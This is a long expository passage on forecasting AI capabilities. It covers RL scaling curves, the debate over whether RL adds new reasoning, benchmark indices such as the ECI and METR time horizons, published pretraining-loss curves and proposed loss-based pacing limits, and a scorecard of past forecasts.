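Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one attempt succeeds and gives the algorithm something to reinforce. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 1.6%. A model that succeeds 99% of the time will get all 16 attempts right 85% of the time, and it learns nothing when that happens. Progress tends to slow once most of the training problems are either easy or out of reach.

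Long runs can also go wrong. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, in eight successive runs. Scores on the validation problems fell towards the end of the first run. The training penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, so the team replaced that copy with a more recent one, and scores began to rise again. Later the team added new kinds of problem, penalised answers that never ended, and changed the number of attempts per problem. Nobody could have forecast the final score by extending a curve from the first run, because the later gains depended on decisions the team had not yet made. A forecast of RL progress therefore has to assume a fixed training recipe.

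### A curve for RL compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, proposed an S-shaped curve for such a recipe:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the average pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, because the denominator is 2 when C equals Cmid. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. All four constants are specific to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe.

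The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, much of it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 random problems from a collection of about 53,000 and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each set-aside problem 16 times. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because scores rise very quickly at the start and do not yet follow the curve.

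They fitted the curve to the early part of a run, extended it, and continued training to see whether the scores matched it. They extended the curve from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours in a series of comparison runs, from 50,000 to 100,000 in the longest run, and from 16,000 to 45,000 with a larger mixture-of-experts model. The later scores stayed close to the curves. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings that differed by at most 1.5 points either way, so the researchers treat 2 points as the margin of error on A.

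They also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the longest run. Using the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%, although the scores levelled off near 65%. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%. When they dropped the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74% and the S-shaped curve's did not change.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the rest of a stable run, but the forecasts extend to only two to three times the compute used in the fit, compared with 6.7 times for the pretraining forecasts in Apple's study. The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on the AIME rose steadily too, but the researchers focused on forecasting scores on the held-out problems.

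The recipe can matter as much as compute. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts, and the researchers' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A forecaster who knows how much compute a rival laboratory will use, but not its recipe, can't predict the result from this curve.

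#### The straight-line version

Many runs stop before the scores level off. For these, researchers often use a log-linear law:

R(C) = Rref + b × log10(C/Cref)

Rref is the score at some chosen amount of compute Cref, and b is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. The law approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve and has one fewer constant to estimate once the starting score is known. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on training a large reasoning model, describes log-linear gains that continued over many thousands of steps. The law must eventually fail, because a score that keeps rising along a straight line will pass 100%.

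### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

In an invented example, two models both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 10 units of compute. The second has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its halfway point at 21 units.

| RL compute | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 100% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 0.3 |
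| 5 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 46.7 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| 50 | 53.3 | 76.3 | 23.0 |
| 100 | 56.4 | 86.1 | 29.8 |

At 5 units the two scores differ by about 2 points, and at 100 units by about 30. A forecaster who stopped at 5 units would need very precise scores to tell the models apart. On a test of 30 questions with 32 attempts at each, chance variation between attempts gives the score a standard error of up to 1.6 points. With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, as in the Meta study, that error is at most 0.4 points, though differences between training runs add to it.

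A straight line has the opposite problem. For the model with the 60% ceiling, a log-linear law exactly fits the scores at 5, 10 and 20 units. Its prediction is only 1.3 points too high at 40 units, but about 6 points too high at 100. At 1,000 units it predicts 84%, but the model's score is just under 60%.

The table also shows why an accurate forecast late in a run may take little skill. The model with the lower ceiling gains only 3 points between 50 and 100 units, so a forecast of no further progress after 50 units would be almost right. Forecasts made while the score is still climbing are a better test.

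#### A test on other subjects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on ordinary benchmarks, including some in subjects the model had not trained on. They trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. A separate copy also trained on 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

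Both laws fitted the early scores well, accounting for about 85% to 99% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for the average of the five, but less reliable for coding and planning. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the model trained on both subjects levelled off and followed the S-shaped curve more closely on most benchmarks. The early fits were too similar for a forecaster to know which law to use.

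The fitted ceilings were often meaningless. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was 100%, with the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours. For the other model, the same scores on that test gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such numbers as limits on what the model could eventually do.

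### The same training can help one model and harm another

Cheng and colleagues also gave the mathematics training to Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
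| ACPBench | planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| CodeContests | competitive programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ToolUse | calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, but Gemma did neither, so a developer who had seen only the Qwen results would have predicted Gemma's wrongly. The models came from different makers, and Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions while Qwen was a base model, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

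Some of the changes may have little to do with reasoning. In one tool-use problem, the Qwen model made the correct request both before and after training, but after training it also invented a continuation of the conversation and repeated the request. The test counted this as a failure.

### What the base model foretells

If the effect of RL depends on the model it starts from, a developer may be able to predict the result from a measurement of the base model. Testing this properly requires running RL on many base models, which is very expensive at full size. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used small chess models instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before moving, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward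 only if it found every move of the solution. The study covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, across four of the model sizes.

Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. When the researchers ranked the models by loss and by their fitted scores at a fixed amount of RL compute, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 in strength at the smallest amount and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. The researchers combined the two findings in one law:

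score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × log10(RL compute / reference compute)

Here f turns the loss into a score at the reference compute, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The law worked well for predicting runs that the researchers had left out of the fit, provided they supplied the actual pretraining loss. It worked less well on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve and their slopes came out too small.

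A developer still couldn't make this forecast from pretraining alone, because finding f and g requires RL runs on other models with the same recipe. Chess also has fixed rules and a tiny vocabulary. To test whether the pattern holds in language, Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model largely on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 checkpoints, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. This supports the pattern in language, but it doesn't show that the law would work for a frontier model, because the test covered only one model size and one pretraining run.

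#### Counting rare successes

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that base models that solve more problems when given many attempts also tend to score higher after RL. They saved checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model during pretraining and ran RL on each until it stopped improving. The checkpoints with higher pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, on both school and competition mathematics. Part of this relation is unsurprising, since a model that starts ahead may stay ahead, and it is less useful for predicting how much each model will gain.

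The gain from RL depended heavily on the content of the pretraining text. An extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics made RL much more effective on competition problems, whereas a model four times the size started with a higher score but did not gain more. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL could raise the GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%, but for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with certain random seeds did not improve. The main results for those checkpoints include only the runs that improved, which makes early RL look more reliable than it was.

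Before RL, a base model might have the individual skills a problem needs, and it might also be able to produce a whole solution at least occasionally. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) separated these two abilities using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Doing both in that order turns 48210 into 82104 and then 12104. Each problem required two to four steps, each applying one of these operations.

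Qu trained three small models until they could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but did not show them mixed sequences. None of them solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. After identical RL, two still scored zero, while the third, a Gemma model, reached 47.6%. Its training records show that it improved because it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, which was enough for the algorithm to build on. When Qu gave one of the other models 100 examples of mixed sequences before RL, it scored 6.4%, and RL raised its accuracy to 45.2%.

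This toy experiment suggests that a developer who wants to know whether RL will work should look for rare successes on the training problems, because a model that scores zero on a separate test may still occasionally solve them. Measuring individual skills was less useful. Some models improved through RL even though they failed almost every isolated test of the second operation, and Qu does not claim that testing skills separately gives a better forecast than looking at whole solutions.

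### Does RL add reasoning or make existing reasoning more likely?

These findings bear on a dispute about whether RL teaches models new ways to reason or makes them more likely to use reasoning they could already produce but seldom did. Either would raise accuracy on a single attempt, so researchers compare models before and after RL by giving each many attempts at a problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics, coding and image-based problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training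 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made correct answers more frequent without adding new reasoning, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so the researchers read its working for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in coding, where guessing is very unlikely to succeed because a program must pass a set of tests.

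Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and reported that it found solutions the base model could not, improving most where the base model had been weakest. They argued that RL must run long enough to have this effect. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

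#### Both outcomes in one experiment

Training length can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues saw both outcomes after the same 200 steps. They sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after the mathematics training.

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
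| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

BoxNet is a set of 100 planning problems about moving boxes to their targets. Both models solved many more of them after RL, although Gemma's single-attempt accuracy fell. On the mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell slightly. In general, the number of solvable problems grew most where the base model had rarely succeeded.

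The AIME figures are weaker evidence than they look because each year's test has only 30 questions, and Qwen's changes at 1,024 attempts came from two questions in each year's test. The questions Qwen "lost" include one that the base model had solved only once in 1,024 attempts. The BoxNet gains involve many more problems.

A change at 1,024 attempts doesn't show whether the reasoning is new. If a model uses the right method once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024. If RL raises the rate to once in 100, success within 1,024 attempts is almost certain. The problem would appear newly solvable even though the model already used the method occasionally. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of RL, changing the frequency of existing methods is enough to produce both the gains and the losses.

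They also compared the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training. With 16 responses per question, the average number of different methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the view that RL concentrates responses on fewer methods. But 12.7% of the responses after RL used a method absent from the 16 earlier responses to the same question. Some of these methods may not be new, because a method that the model used 10% of the time before RL would be missing from a sample of 16 in nearly one case in five.

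A model can stop solving a problem after training, and chance does not always explain the loss. One programming problem asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and coding, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote exceeded the time limit. On another problem, the same training raised the number of successes from 0 to 74.

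Bansal and colleagues explain the dispute differently, suggesting that the narrowing comes from training the model on worked solutions before RL. In their experiments, RL slightly lowered pass@32 after such training, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model. The earlier training can't account for all of the narrowing, since Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones when given enough attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may have been too few for the base model to overtake.

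Experiments with the chess models suggest that what RL adds varies from problem to problem. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This mixture would help explain why accuracy on a single attempt can rise without much change in the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

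#### What each answer means for a forecast

If RL only makes existing reasoning more frequent, a developer can estimate the limit before training by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. The base model's pass@k at a large k would then be a ceiling for pass@1 after RL. In all of Cheng and colleagues' results in the table, even on BoxNet, pass@1 after training was below the base model's pass@1024. But the ceiling was a poor estimate of the score. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

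RL may exceed even that ceiling if it can also make new combinations of skills usable. In Qu's experiment, the model that had seen 100 mixed sequences solved 18% of the test problems within 64 attempts before RL, and 45.2% with a single attempt afterwards. More attempts before RL might have revealed a higher ceiling, but when successes are very rare, the number of attempts needed soon becomes impractical. A short trial of the planned RL recipe is then probably more informative than further sampling from the base model, although the trial's early scores won't show where the gains will stop.

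## Forecasting future models from past ones

Regulators, investors and most researchers have neither the developer's recipe nor the compute needed to train small models or run a short trial of reinforcement learning. But they can forecast from the public record of hundreds of finished models, which includes release dates, test scores and sometimes estimates of training compute. They put the models on a common scale, fit a trend against compute or release date, and extend it.

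### Putting different models on one scale

Compute alone is a poor measure of a model's abilities, because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed using benchmark scores to get round this problem. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A family is one developer's series of similar models in several sizes. They then looked for the weighted combinations of scores that varied most between models. One combination, roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

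They treat these few combinations as a model's underlying capabilities, S, and assume that

S = θ × log(C) + ν

score on another task = σ(β × S + α)

C is training compute and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Each family has its own θ and ν, but all families share β and α. This means that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the new task even if they come from different families. Ten times the compute raised the main capability measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by 0.13 in its older OPT family.

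Sharing β and α lets a forecaster fit the second equation to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. But the method first needs the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that it can't forecast a family that nobody has tested yet.

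The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single score for general ability. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The underlying idea comes from examinations. Each model has an ability, each test has a difficulty, and

chance of success = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

where a sets how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no meaning apart from that scale. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which hides any model that is strong in mathematics and weak elsewhere.

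METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a scale with a more natural unit, the time a task takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR gives models and people the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, discusses the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 50 minutes. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person.

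The time horizon depends heavily on the measured time people take to complete the tasks. METR averages the successful human attempts and ignores the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could still affect the doubling time.

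### What a given amount of compute can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well a model pretrained with a given amount of compute can perform after all its later training. They gathered about 5,000 existing results, tested more than 2,000 further models, and drew a "capability boundary" for each of six benchmarks. The boundary is an S-shaped curve fitted so that 98% of models at each level of compute score below it. At 10^24 operations, it was 54% on the hardest problems in MATH and 83% on a test of following instructions.

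Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by fitting them to models from one period and counting how many models from the next period, usually three months long, scored above them. A perfect boundary would have 2% of models above it. On four benchmarks, including graduate-level science and multi-step reasoning about stories, the share was within 2 percentage points of that. This is a wide margin, since it allows anything from no models to 4%. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well. Its calibration error averaged 3.6 points over all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. They tested the curves only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so the results concern stability over time and don't show that the curves extend to larger models.

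Mathematics was the main exception. In a related analysis by model size, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the earliest and latest models in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, where later training adds much more. Forecasts from pretraining compute therefore go out of date fastest in subjects where developers are still finding better ways to train reasoning.

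### Extending the trend over time

Developers of the strongest models no longer publish their compute, so outsiders often use the release date instead, as a proxy for improvements in compute, algorithms, data and later training. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models, each time fitting to earlier models and predicting the best scores among later ones. Predicting benchmark scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Using the date to predict a general capability score, and that score to predict the benchmark, cut the error to 8.2 points. In Apple's study, an intermediate step through pretraining loss made forecasts worse, so an intermediate measure helps only if it tracks the final score well. Some of the test windows in the Pimpale study lasted just two months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for a year or more ahead.

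Forecasting by extending past scores over time becomes inaccurate when the rate of progress changes, as it did after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning traces. Extending the slower trend from GPT-4o's score of 129 in May 2024 would have predicted a score of about 141 two years later, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 in April 2026.

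Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the data up to a given date and scoring its predictions for the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The two-line method also relies on hindsight, because forecasters in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed.

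The timing of the speed-up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and a 40% speed-up in METR's horizon to October of that year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If so, a line through the best model at each date partly reflects which company was ahead, and two doublings at different companies wouldn't mean that the whole industry had sped up fourfold.

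Estimates of a recent change in growth are especially sensitive to where the new trend is assumed to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own version of the index, on which the model Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend. Growth rose 1.9-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, the next in the series.

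METR's horizon has had a similar history. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated a doubling every 7 months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, but that more recent models suggested a doubling every 3.5 months, or about 10 times a year. As a rough check, extending Opus 4.5's horizon by the four and a half months to Mythos Preview gives about 7.5 hours at the slower rate and nearly 12 at the faster one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found "at least" 16 hours, so both forecasts were too low. But single horizons are too uncertain for one model to establish a new rate, and 16 hours is near the top of what METR's tasks can measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so forecasters may soon have trouble checking their forecasts.

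### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss has no top score, so models can't max it out as they can a benchmark. Companies used to keep it secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time in both companies' data.

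OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. The figures are log-perplexities, which are the same as the loss defined earlier, calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token was therefore about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the third model.

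OpenAI had published figures for 13 models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to them, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Under the loss law, the fall should instead slow down if compute grows steadily, because each further drop of the same size requires a larger multiple of compute.

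#### Why did the loss fall faster?

One possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it had not been able to exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Without claiming to have proved this explanation, gw argues that any other should have to beat it.

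If the steep fall happened because delayed improvements arrived together, it should end once OpenAI has used them up. If it happened because AI is speeding up the research, it may continue or get steeper. Less than a year of data from one company is not enough to show which explanation is right.

Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. GPT-4o also used a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change of tokenizer could have hidden some progress in the earlier years. The test text is also code, so adding code to the training data could lower this loss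 without improving a model as much at everything else.

The ECI and MCI, a similar index from METR, show no matching break in 2026. On December 5, METR researchers hypothesized that this discrepancy could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

#### What loss leaves out

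Pretraining loss measures the base model, before reinforcement learning (RL). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI's table gives ECI scores of 129 and 147. OpenAI released the models eleven months apart, but even the smaller gap, 18 points, equals three years of progress at the rate for models without long reasoning traces.

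Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and the ECI score rose from 126 to 153. A forecaster who had seen only the loss curve would have concluded that the models had hardly improved.

#### Limits on development tied to loss

Pachocki proposed that developers slow themselves down by adopting common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute here because a company that finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute could stay within a compute limit, but would still be bound by the loss limit. Cotra called loss a natural measure to set limits around.

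A limit on pretraining loss would not count gains from RL, so a company that had reached it could still use RL to make its models much stronger, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do this, although RL brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited and use them as soon as the limit was lifted. A common loss limit is also hard to define while companies use different tokenizers and data. Kaplan welcomes shared measures for pacing and considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for loss's drawbacks as a limit.

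Setting the limit also requires knowing which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted this for the losses OpenAI has already passed. Pachocki does forecast further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but without named tests or scores it will be hard to tell whether the forecast came true. A loss limit combined with tests of the finished model seems more defensible than a loss limit alone.

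### How recorded forecasts turned out

Four sets of forecasts about reasoning, all recorded before the outcome, give some idea of how outsiders have done.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | far too low |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | happened in July 2025 | odds too low |
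| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, simple agent | early 2025 | 54% | about 74% | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, best agent | early 2025 | 87% | about 81% | slightly too high |
| Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | early 2025 | above 50% "plausible" | 37.5% without tools, about 50% with | too high without tools |

The MATH forecast came from the 2021 competition that Bowman cited as an example of forecasters doing badly. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the professional forecasters commissioned by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt expected it to pass 50% only in 2025. Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022, after extra training on technical text and with a vote among many sampled answers. The one-year forecast scores 0.13 on the skill formula from weather forecasting, which is barely better than assuming no progress.

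The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) and specialists about the Olympiad. Three years later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. One event isn't enough to show that an 8.6% forecast was badly calibrated, since events given that probability should happen about one time in twelve. But together with the MATH result, it suggests that forecasters were extending a trend that reasoning methods were about to break.

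SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on it for a simple agent and for the best agent anyone would build. They fitted a line to predict users' ratings of models from the date, and a curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agent was about 6 points too high. That error was still only about a third of the error from assuming no change from the 62% that an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached, which gives the forecast a skill score of about 0.67. The forecast for the simple agent was about 20 points below the 74% that a simple agent reached, because newer models needed much less help from the software around them. This second comparison isn't exact, since the 74% came from a different simple agent than the one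 in the forecast.

"Humanity's Last Exam", which introduced a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, said models could plausibly exceed 50% on it by the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools, and the best systems with web search and code reached about 50%. The forecast gave no probability, so nobody can score it properly, but it was much closer than the one for MATH. The forecasts from 2025 included some that were too high and some that were too low, whereas the two earlier ones were both too low. With so few cases, this difference may be chance, but the later forecasters had also seen several years of rapid progress.

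### When the trend itself changes

The largest errors came from changes in the trend, which a close fit to past data can't rule out. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues warned that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, might mark the start of a new method that would make progress faster than they predicted. They had fitted nearly all their forecasts to models that improved mainly through pretraining.

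Forecasters can at least watch for signs that a trend has changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting a boundary when too many new models score above it. The same rule works for any forecast with an error range. One result outside the range may be luck, but several on the same side mean the trend has probably changed. It also helps to separately track factors that might change the rate, such as pretraining loss, the amount of RL and how much reasoning a model does per question. A combined trend line can hide a change in one of them until it is well under way.

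A forecast should allow for a change in the trend. The ECI's rate of growth has clearly changed once, and perhaps twice, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. This limited evidence suggests a chance of roughly 25% to 40% of another change in any given year. If the best score is 162 and the current trend is 14 points a year, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that the trend continues, 15% that it doubles and 15% that it falls back to 6 points a year. The scores after a year would then be 176, 190 and 168. Their weighted average is 177, almost the same as extending the current trend, but the range covers 22 points. The 15% chance of reaching 190 may matter more than the average to a regulator deciding how soon a safeguard must be ready.

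## Measuring how far wording, format and chance move a score

A model's score depends partly on how the tester words and formats the questions, and partly on chance. Prompt sensitivity is the effect of wording and format on the score when the problem itself stays the same. Forecasts from small training runs or past models assume that a finished model will have one definite score. A forecast within 2 points of the result is less impressive if a few extra quotation marks can change the score by 5 points.

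Melanie Sclar and colleagues developed an early test, FormatSpread, that varies only formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, notes that they found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Later studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity remains in current models and how much of it came from the way answers were scored.

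### Making and checking the variants

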